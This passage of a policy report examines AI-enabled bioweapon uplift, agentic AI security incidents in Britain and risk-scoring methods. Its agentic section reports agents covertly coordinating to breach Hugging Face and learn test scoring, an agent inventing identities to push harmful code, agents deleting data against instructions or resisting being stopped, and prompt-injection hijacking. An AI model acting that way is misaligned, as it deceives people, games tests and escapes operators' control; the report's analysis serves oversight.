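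*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) finds a second explanation in the participants' conversations with the models, which often gave wrong advice. The analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also shows that 2026 models give better advice on the same problems. This makes the trial less reassuring, because newer models can correct bad advice, though not a lack of manual skill. The analysis doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because better advice helps only people who ask the right questions and can carry out the answers, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

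Only another laboratory trial could settle the matter, and nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. Participants in the 2025 trial began with models such as o3 and received GPT-5 partway through, and these models are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster expected 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core sequence if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts deserve some caution because, before seeing the 2025 results, the same panel had predicted 27 per cent for the AI group, and the virologists on it had predicted 40 per cent. Those predictions were far too high, and the panel may have overcorrected.

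Some specialists think tacit knowledge was never much of a defence. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so it is risky to count on attackers being inexperienced. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), written for RAND, makes a similar argument and discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows how far a determined person can get, but chemistry is an imperfect guide to biology, where cells can die or become contaminated without a beginner noticing.

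A biological weapons programme also needs more than knowledge and manual skill. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away more reassured than the headlines had led her to expect. They described biological weapons as hard to make and poor as weapons, and she thinks near-term AI may not change this much. According to Cross and Carus, a militarily useful programme needs money, equipment, buildings and an experienced organisation, which puts it beyond most groups without state backing. A chatbot can't supply the buildings, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that agents may take over some of the organising, by coordinating tasks and changing plans when something goes wrong. That is plausible, given what agents can already do on computer networks, but nobody has shown it in a laboratory.

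Lack of knowledge is therefore one of several barriers. AI has probably lowered it, though the only large trial could not measure precisely by how much, and the effect has probably grown since then.

### Who would use it

There is little historical evidence of would-be attackers who lacked only instructions. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Japan was the only country to use biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War.

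Cross and Carus think states have given up biological weapons mainly because the weapons aren't much use. An army can't aim a contagious disease or call it back, and COVID-19 showed everyone how such a disease spreads. The treaty ban and the general revulsion matter too, but in their view states found it easy to give up weapons they didn't want. They criticise the belief that technology drives the decision to adopt a weapon, which they call technological determinism. They point out that biology has advanced enormously while the number of countries believed to be pursuing biological weapons has fallen to a record low.

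That low count might partly reflect concealment, since programmes of this kind are secret and look much like ordinary research. Cross and Carus themselves say that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme, the largest of all. They also accept that having a capability can shape a government's intentions. If AI made biological weapons more precise or more predictable, it would weaken the reason they give for states' lack of interest.

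They do expect states to use biology on a small scale, for assassination and sabotage, where it is hard to prove who was responsible. The UK Government, with Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands, has since concluded that Russia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a biological toxin, which supports this expectation. Nothing in the British account suggests that AI played a part.

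Some of the reasons states hold back don't apply to a small group that wants mass death. Several specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995 and killed 13 people. That was a chemical attack, but it shows that such groups have existed. Cross and Carus accept that apocalyptic groups are an exception, but say exhaustive searches have found none active today.

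There is better evidence that violent groups will use AI for other kinds of weapons. The Irish Times reports that a July 2026 University of Cambridge study found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI tools to design explosive devices, among other purposes. This shows that terrorists will ask chatbots for technical help. It also fits the view of Cross and Carus, because the militants asked about bombs.

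In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who might have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Some requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. State laboratories also study pathogens to make vaccines, so a worrying request may be innocent, and outsiders can't check the company's judgement. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said in the same article that today's chatbots have a fairly limited effect on biological risk. He was more concerned about future models built for biological research.

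Some actors would probably use AI for biological harm, but there appear to be few of them. Whether such a small number justifies a national programme depends on how likely each actor is to succeed and how many people a successful attack would kill.

### Putting numbers on the danger

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) attempts that calculation for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti, who later co-wrote the laboratory trial, multiplies the number of people at a given level of education by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.

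He then changes some of these figures to represent a future AI that is a good coach in both laboratory work and attack planning. Among the roughly 20 million people in his model with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the share able to make a virus rises from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent, and the share who would try doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Across all the groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, most of which would have no deaths of this kind and a very few an enormous number.

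Righetti's estimate is very uncertain. His 90 per cent range for the chance of an epidemic with AI coaching runs from 0.15 per cent, the same as his central estimate without coaching, to 13 per cent. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates, of 0.1 per cent without coaching and 0.6 per cent with it. Righetti also assumes that more people will try once the task gets easier, which is reasonable but is part of what Cross and Carus dispute.

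Righetti's scenario assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus. In the laboratory trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on the core sequence of tasks. The comparison is rough, because the trial's tasks were easier than making a virus and many participants were still students, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped much less than his scenario assumes.

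Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the probability of a broader danger, a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before the respondents saw the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. They had earlier considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the others, and on that assumption the median rose to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus only roughly double their estimate of the risk, because an attacker would still have to want to cause an outbreak and succeed at every other step.

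These estimates are far less alarming than some public statements. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, told The Irish Times that the coming year could bring "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". Hausenloy, a co-author of the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, gave no probability, so his statement may not directly contradict the forecasts. A 0.2 per cent chance is one in 500, and governments plan for rarer events. England's flood maps, for example, mark land with a one in 1,000 chance of flooding each year.

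### What public money can do

Governments can do several useful things about the danger of AI-enabled biological harm, although some need laws more than money.

Making a virus from scratch requires physical DNA, even with an AI model's help, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialist companies. These companies can check orders and customers, and refuse suspicious orders. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software can recognise some dangerous sequences even after AI has altered them, though the software will need constant updating. The checks work only if every seller makes them. Harvard's Belfer Center criticised the United States because its screening rules did not bind the whole private market. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from experts, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland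 Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Britain has guidance on screening, and in July 2026 the government was still considering whether to make it compulsory. Such rules cost governments little because the sellers do most of the screening.

AI companies have their own safeguards, which include blocking suspicious questions, vetting customers who want advanced biological capabilities, and setting thresholds at which stricter protections begin. These measures don't depend on public money, but they have gaps. RAND experiments from July 2026, cited by the Forum, suggest that safeguards inside individual biological tools won't be enough, because AI agents may ignore or disable them. RAND recommends several layers of protection, according to the Hindustan Times, so that someone who gets past one still faces the next.

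Governments can also connect information that no one else has in one place. A company may notice an odd series of questions about pathogens without knowing who the customer is, while an intelligence agency may be watching that customer without knowing about the questions. A commentary in TIME argues for partnerships in which staff with security clearance compare what each side knows. Those staff need to be paid, and no single company has much reason to pay them on behalf of the whole industry.

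Most public spending on biosecurity goes to detecting and responding to disease, where the results are easier to see. A British project in 18 hospitals and other health service sites reads all the genetic material in samples from patients with severe respiratory illness, instead of testing for one suspected germ at a time. The UK Government says the project reaches a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Because the method doesn't require doctors to suspect a particular germ first, it should also help with an engineered pathogen.

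This argument supports the spending well but gives only weak grounds for the AI label, since faster diagnosis would save lives mostly in ordinary outbreaks. The label fits better where AI changes what a government needs to buy, such as tests of the biological knowledge in new models, screening that can recognise altered DNA, and ways to tell an engineered organism from a natural one.

Britain has commissioned £1.5 million of research into microbial forensics, the science of working out where a pathogen came from. The government says this has made it easier to tell whether an organism was grown in a laboratory. The sum is small relative to the potential benefit. If Cross and Carus are right that states value biological weapons mainly because they can deny using them, better forensics makes the weapons less attractive to states, though it would do little to deter a cult whose members expected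 to die.

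## The case for treating autonomous AI agents as a security risk

A person who wants to start an epidemic still has to do most of the work, even with help from AI, whereas an AI agent can do damage by itself, sometimes without anyone intending it. Officials call this danger "agentic", but they also use the word for crimes that people commit with agents that follow their instructions, so it isn't always clear which danger they mean.

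### Three meanings of agentic risk

In the first sense, the agent is an attacker's tool. For example, a thief tells an agent to break into a company's network, and the agent does what he says. The danger comes from the thief, and the agent makes him faster or more capable.

In the second case, the agent is a target. Suppose a company lets an agent answer its customers' emails, and an outsider sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the company's invoices. If the agent obeys, the outsider has hijacked it. A hostile person still causes the harm, but does so through the victim's own agent.

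In the third case, which is unauthorized agent action in the strict sense, the agent exceeds its authority even though nobody has tampered with it and its operator didn't ask for what it did. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, reports that in July 2025 an agent owned by the startup Replit deleted a live database after the user had explicitly told it not to.

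The three cases need different remedies. Police can arrest the thief, and the company can restrict what outsiders can send its email agent. The remedy for the database is to limit what the agent can delete, because there is nobody to arrest or keep out.

Even the victim of a cyberattack may not know whether an AI agent carried it out. In late November 2026 an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) led officials to take its online services down. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out that he didn't say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack. Burnham based his view on the speed and nature of the attack, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating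 that view as a completed forensic finding.

### Which meaning officials use

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s interim advice of August 2026 is mainly about the third meaning. It followed a summer of incidents in which frontier models carried out "unsanctioned actions" and sometimes deceived people on the open internet, according to an NCSC statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. According to Professional Security's summary of the advice, an agent may pursue its goal in an undesirable way if the operator hasn't clearly defined the goal and the acceptable means. The NCSC therefore advises operators to run agents in a sandbox (a closed environment that controls what they can reach), be able to stop them immediately, and make it easy for outsiders to see whose agent is contacting them.

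Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* lists more of the NCSC's controls. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and only the permissions its task requires. It should have no network access by default, and the operator should keep logs that nobody can alter. Several of these controls also protect against hijacking, since a hijacked agent can't forward the invoices if it doesn't have permission to open them.

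By November the same agency was using "agentic" in the first sense. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which used "agentic offensive frameworks". According to IBTimes UK, these let a model operate ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and adapt its next attempt. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Adding these attacks to the summer's incidents to get a total for "agentic" harm would mix deliberate attacks with accidents.

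American federal work starts from a different problem, that agencies want to use agents but are afraid to. In January 2026, CAISI asked for information about securing agents and said that security concerns "hinder adoption today". Crovitz and colleagues quote this in their work for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. They divide the security concerns into three kinds. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. In hijacking, an attacker takes over an agent already in use. Misbehaviour needs no attacker and happens because developers can't yet guarantee that a model will behave reliably.

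Poisoning and hijacking fall under the second meaning, and misbehaviour under the third. The list leaves out agents run by criminals themselves, which makes sense in a document about agents the government might buy. The emphasis on adversaries also fits CAISI's remit, which includes searching for backdoors in foreign systems.

The two countries recommend similar controls. In May 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents. According to Biometric Update, the guidance called for a central check on every action an agent takes. Such a check can stop a forbidden action without anyone first working out whether the agent has been hijacked or has made a mistake.

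Ministers have been less careful with the terms. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, defines loss of control as the case where autonomous systems "evade human oversight", which is the third meaning. In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warns of both failures and malicious use. The announcement also promises work on "incidents involving AI agents", a phrase that covers all three meanings.

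### What agents have done

In the best-known case of attackers using an agent, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The agent also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account. If it is right, the campaign shows how much labour an agent can save a spy. It is little evidence on whether agents will disobey their users, because this one broke its developer's rules but did what its users wanted.

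In July 2026, AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being prompted to do so. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep apart from one another. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says the agents found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. METR, which investigated, thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

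A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked the Australian government's website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity by its agents. This number shows how far the agents reached, but the notified organisations were not necessarily harmed.

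Unlike most of the other incident reports, AISI's includes the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. The institute ran 122 tests of cyber ability and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, which anyone may inspect and help to write, and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. AISI knew of no real-world harm, but said it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person.

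Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, went wrong. Those runs contained 19 actions, nearly two each, so dividing actions by runs gives almost 16 per cent and overstates how many runs were affected. The sample is also small, and a standard 95 per cent interval suggests that the long-run share, if AISI repeated the test many times under the same conditions, would be between about 4.5 and 14 per cent.

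That range allows only for chance, and the test conditions matter much more. AISI had switched off some of the models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, and had deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do online. Because the test measured cyber ability, the agents were already doing the work of attackers. An agent that reconciles a firm's accounts has its safeguards on and can open only a few programs, and its task gives it no reason to attack anything. If the 8 per cent figure applied to such work, a company that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would presumably have noticed unsanctioned actions in about 80 of them each day.

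The test might also miss some dangers of ordinary use. Agents used at work often hold real passwords, and few companies watch them as closely as AISI does. The 8 per cent figure is best read as a measure of what agents do under the test's conditions, not of how often those conditions arise in practice.

Evidence from ordinary use is mostly anecdotal. Besides the Replit case, Crovitz and colleagues describe an agent that began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. It ignored her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Miller, in *Cyber security*, reports that when his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secret credentials from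 a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so someone who read only the final result would probably have missed them. Miller works in AI security and has a commercial interest in showing that agents are risky, but the behaviour he describes is ordinary enough to be believable.

### The objection from badly run tests

Several of the most alarming incidents happened because someone set up a test wrongly. Anthropic found that a few of its models had reached real organisations' systems during cyber tests, after an error left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that cases like this are failures of configuration and monitoring,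 and that no model went rogue in the dramatic sense.

He is largely right about Anthropic's cases. When a model attacks a real company after its operators have told it that everything is simulated, the attack is real, but it is weak evidence that agents exceed their instructions.

His explanation fits other cases less well. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and its failure to list forbidden acts doesn't fully explain why one of them invented people to deceive a stranger. Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction. The model determined what each agent did with the access its set-up gave it.

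Configuration mistakes are probably common outside the laboratory too. In Professional Security, Andrew Bolster of the software security company Black Duck says that most organisations' sandboxes are much weaker than they believe. His company's research found that 84 per cent of teams want a person to check an agent's output before it reaches live systems, but only 30 per cent have a formally governed process for AI coding tools. If OpenAI, Anthropic and a government institute can all misconfigure their systems, a hospital trust probably can too. The danger is therefore still real, and the objection is a good reason to spend money on containment.

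### Whether the harm could reach national scale

Deleting a company's database is disastrous for the company but does little harm to the country, so agents would have to be capable of much wider damage to count as a national security risk.

A cyber-attack shut the factories of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, and the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company and its suppliers going, as Miller recounts. An AI agent that shut the factories by accident would leave the same suppliers unpaid. But no known agent incident has done nearly as much damage, and in the AISI case one alert person was enough to prevent the most serious harm.

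The argument for expecting worse is that agents act quickly and many copies of the same model can run at once. The Cabinet Office says a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than those governments are designed to handle. A careless employee makes mistakes in one office, but thousands of companies may use the same model. If an update made the model delete the wrong files in one task out of a hundred, all of those companies could have the problem on the same morning.

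The speed of agents is already a problem when attackers use them. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents tried stolen passwords in many systems at once. A bank then has to change its passwords before the agents can use them, and may have to take services offline to do so, which can also harm customers. The law firm sells advice on such incidents, but the DWP case similarly left people unable to use online services, although pensions and benefits still arrived.

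According to the NCSC, attackers in the recent wave exploited old weaknesses, and their agents gave them no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. The agents made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Old remedies, such as installing updates promptly, still work, but organisations that have put them off for years without being attacked are now at greater risk.

Narayan has said it is "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents will breach Britain's cyber defences. That prediction seems safe, but a breach could range from a defaced web page to a failed power grid. The case that agents could cause national-scale harm is already fairly strong when criminals or hostile states control them. For agents that exceed their authority unprompted, the case rests on the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents joined the same unsanctioned attack, and on reasoning about what might happen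 if they attacked a more important target.

### What existing law covers

A government doesn't need a new category for something its laws already handle. The minister Baroness Lloyd took roughly this position in February 2026. Her written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, said that a range of existing rules, including data protection and online safety law, already applied to AI systems. Britain's financial regulators have taken the same approach in draft guidance on cyber risk, published for consultation in November. According to A&O Shearman, the guidance would explain how current requirements apply to banks and insurers without adding new rules.

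Existing law handles the first meaning well, because a person who uses an agent to break into a network commits the same crime as one who types the commands himself. It handles unprompted action by an agent much less well. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, and there may be no such person when an agent under test breaks into a company by itself.

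Product law also leaves a gap. The Consumer Protection Act of 1987 lets people claim compensation for injuries and damage to private property caused by defective products, but lawyers disagree about whether software on its own counts as a product. If an agent deleted a company's business records, the company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the contract may not resolve the dispute. If an agent discloses or destroys information without an attacker's involvement, the parties may disagree about whether it was a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limit of the technology, and then about whether the developer, the supplier or the user should pay.

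The argument that existing law falls short is more persuasive for Britain than for the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks continuously and to report serious incidents promptly, and the EU's code of practice covers loss of control. Britain has no equivalent statute.

### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

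Britain's main attempt to fill the gap is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill updates rules from 2018 that require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to protect their networks. It extends those rules to data centres and managed IT providers and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Members of Parliament tried to add AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill well before the summer's incidents. In February 2026, the Conservative Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous system, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Another amendment would have allowed the Secretary of State to obtain last-resort powers, which supporters called a kill switch. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security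 and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* listed three possible causes of an AI emergency: hostile use by states and others, the capacity of autonomous systems for cyber-attacks, and systems that escape human oversight. The list separates hostile use from loss of oversight more clearly than most ministerial statements do.

The UK government rejected a kill switch proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop others from building or misusing them. After the Hugging Face breach, it tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers will settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

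According to Miller, the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. This wording fits the third meaning best. It could also cover the second, because a company whose agent has been hijacked has lost control of it. It hardly fits the first, since a criminal using his own agent still controls it. Most of the attacks that the NCSC reported in November would therefore fall outside the clause, though the Bill's general rules might still apply to them.

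Miller objects to the phrase about oversight because a company can't lose oversight it never had, and many companies don't know what their agents are doing. Read literally, the clause could cover a careful firm whose monitoring failed but not a careless one that never monitored its agents. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons what sort of incident the clause would cover, he said he might need to answer by letter.

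The wording does say oversight *or* control, and a firm that has never monitored its agent may still lose control of it. The secondary legislation could also count a failure to set up any oversight as a loss. These replies answer most of the objection for incidents that cause damage. They don't help with near misses, such as HelmGuard's agent trying to access credentials, because under the Bill companies would report those voluntarily or not at all. Spencer's February proposal would have dealt with near misses more directly. The Cabinet Office said in October that it would look at how to identify and report them, but it had not yet decided on any measures.

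Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the powers in the Bill's new clause go too far. She reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the Bill. She also complains that the government tabled the clause so late that Parliament had little time to examine it.

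Smith's description is much wider than Miller's, and the eventual regulations will determine which is more accurate. She worries that Britain has no general-purpose frontier model of its own and depends on foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. A rule that made more developers hold back would also delay British access to tools that find software flaws. But a law that could not reach foreign developers would miss almost everyone who builds these agents.

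The Bill was still not law on 1 December 2026, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said the government "will pass" it after tabling another amendment, promising a review of whether the rules should cover government services. As the Bill stood, its new duties might not have applied to the department that attackers had hit the week before.

### Whether a separate category helps

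For the first two meanings, a separate category adds little. The NCSC already deals with hackers, whether or not they use agents. A new office for agentic attacks might slow the response if victims had to work out which kind of attack they had suffered before they knew whom to call. During the Lords debates, Lord Birt complained more broadly about fragmentation and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. He said the Bill was too narrow because it covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. The government rejected his proposal and has since funded a National Agentic Security Unit.

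The third meaning makes a better case, because the existing system is designed to deal with attackers, and here there may not be one. Investigators of an ordinary attack ask who did it and how to keep them out. After an agent acts unprompted, they need to know what permission it had, what it did with that permission, and which other organisations run the same model with the same settings. The last question is the most urgent, and no single company can answer it. Airlines learn from one another's near misses because a fault in one aircraft may be present in every aircraft of that type.

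This argument depends on organisations keeping good records. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security that the NCSC wants firms to monitor an agent as they would a user, but that nobody budgets for it. A firm that can't say what its agent did has nothing to send to investigators. The category would therefore help most at firms that already follow the NCSC's advice, but the firms that ignore it probably have the most incidents.

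The name officials give the category also matters because it can affect who gets blamed. The British Budget uses the phrase "rogue agentic incidents", and the press often uses the word "rogue" too. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar. A company that neglects basic safeguards is still open to criticism for what its agent does, even if it calls the agent rogue. Out-Law reports that some commentators even asked whether the developers had publicised their incidents as a stunt to show how powerful their products were.

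The suspicion of a stunt doesn't explain why AISI, which has no product to sell, reported an embarrassing failure of its own. Montel's criticism is harder to answer. TechRadar notes that none of the companies has yet been punished for failing to contain its agents, and the word "rogue" does make that easier to accept. But agents can be treated as a security risk without using the word. The NCSC refers instead to "unsanctioned actions", which raises the question of who was supposed to sanction them. Narayan has told developers not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks, which leaves the responsibility with them.

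The word "rogue" is still useful. It conveys that the operator didn't want the result, which "software failure" might not, and it warns network defenders that the intruder may keep trying other routes. To keep that warning without excusing the people responsible, a public body could publish what the agent did in each incident, what its operator had permitted, and who had failed to set the limits.

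## How threats from dual-use capabilities are assessed

A government that wants to fund protection against AI agents or AI-enabled biological harm has to compare these dangers with floods, power cuts and bombs. The standard methods of assessing risk work best for events that happen often, or for enemies whose aims intelligence agencies understand. But nobody is known to have started an epidemic with an engineered virus, and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions isn't an enemy in the usual sense.

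### The standard formulas

Security analysts usually treat a threat as a combination of two things:

threat = intent × capability

Someone poses little threat without both the intent to cause harm and the ability to do it. A shopkeeper who wants to burn down the bakery next door but can't start a fire lacks the ability, and a firefighter who knows how to burn it down but doesn't want to lacks the intent.

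To get from threat to risk, analysts add how exposed the target is and how bad the damage would be:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be calculated as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the yearly chance that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone tries to burn down a bakery, half of such attempts succeed, and a fire costs £300,000. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × £300,000, or £3,000 a year. Sprinklers that limited the damage to £100,000 would cut the risk to £1,000 a year, so they would be worth buying if they cost less than £2,000 a year.

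Because the formula multiplies three quantities, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. The formula also treats them as independent, although an attacker who notices a target's defenses may choose a different target.

Dual-use capabilities affect more than one part of the risk formula. A model that finds software flaws makes attackers more capable, but a company that uses it to find and fix its own flaws first becomes less vulnerable. An assessor has to estimate both effects to know whether overall risk rises or falls.

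### How the British register scores a danger

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains how officials score them.

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill. Officials then give each scenario two scores from 1 to 5.

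| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic loss and damage to the environment. For malicious risks, the likelihood score represents both threat and vulnerability in the formula. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition, combines the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability into a single score.

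A cyber-attack on data centres is one of the new entries in the UK's National Risk Register for 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials put its likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent and its impact at "moderate", which here means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

Officials score the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats can change faster. A flood with a 10 per cent chance over five years and an attack with a 10 per cent chance over two both score 4, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year. Anyone using the scores to divide a budget between floods and attacks would have to correct for this. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the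 register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction.

The UK government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change or antimicrobial resistance. It assesses chronic risks by a different method and does not give AI a score of this kind. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on the use and capability of AI. Departments responsible for the scored risks must also show how AI could make each of them worse. The guide's example is cyber-attacks, which AI can automate and make possible for less skilled people.

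Deliberate biological attacks come under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, which have three numbered entries and are on the guide's list of the most significant risks. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* judged that terrorists were more likely to use knives, vehicles or homemade bombs, but did not rule out a CBRN attack. Natural pandemics have their own entry, which rates their impact as catastrophic and their likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies the same worst-case method to infectious diseases in more detail.

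None of these scores shows how much of the danger comes from AI, which governments need to know to budget for AI-enabled biological harm. Unauthorized action by agents is also hard to find in the register. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, loss-of-control scenarios appear in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide to biological risk

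Engineers can estimate the frequency of river floods from records because floods happen often, but records are much less useful for engineered epidemics. Righetti's model put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without AI coaching and 1 per cent with it. The probability of seeing none in 50 years would be 93 per cent at the lower rate and 61 per cent at the higher. The absence of an engineered epidemic over the past 50 years therefore hardly helps to choose between the two estimates, even though they differ almost sevenfold. It helps even less because the technology has changed during that time.

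Without a usable record, assessors must rely on expert judgement. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to do this systematically with a computer model of bioterrorism, after President Bush ordered regular assessments to guide biodefence spending. At the department's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the model and published a damning report in 2008, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

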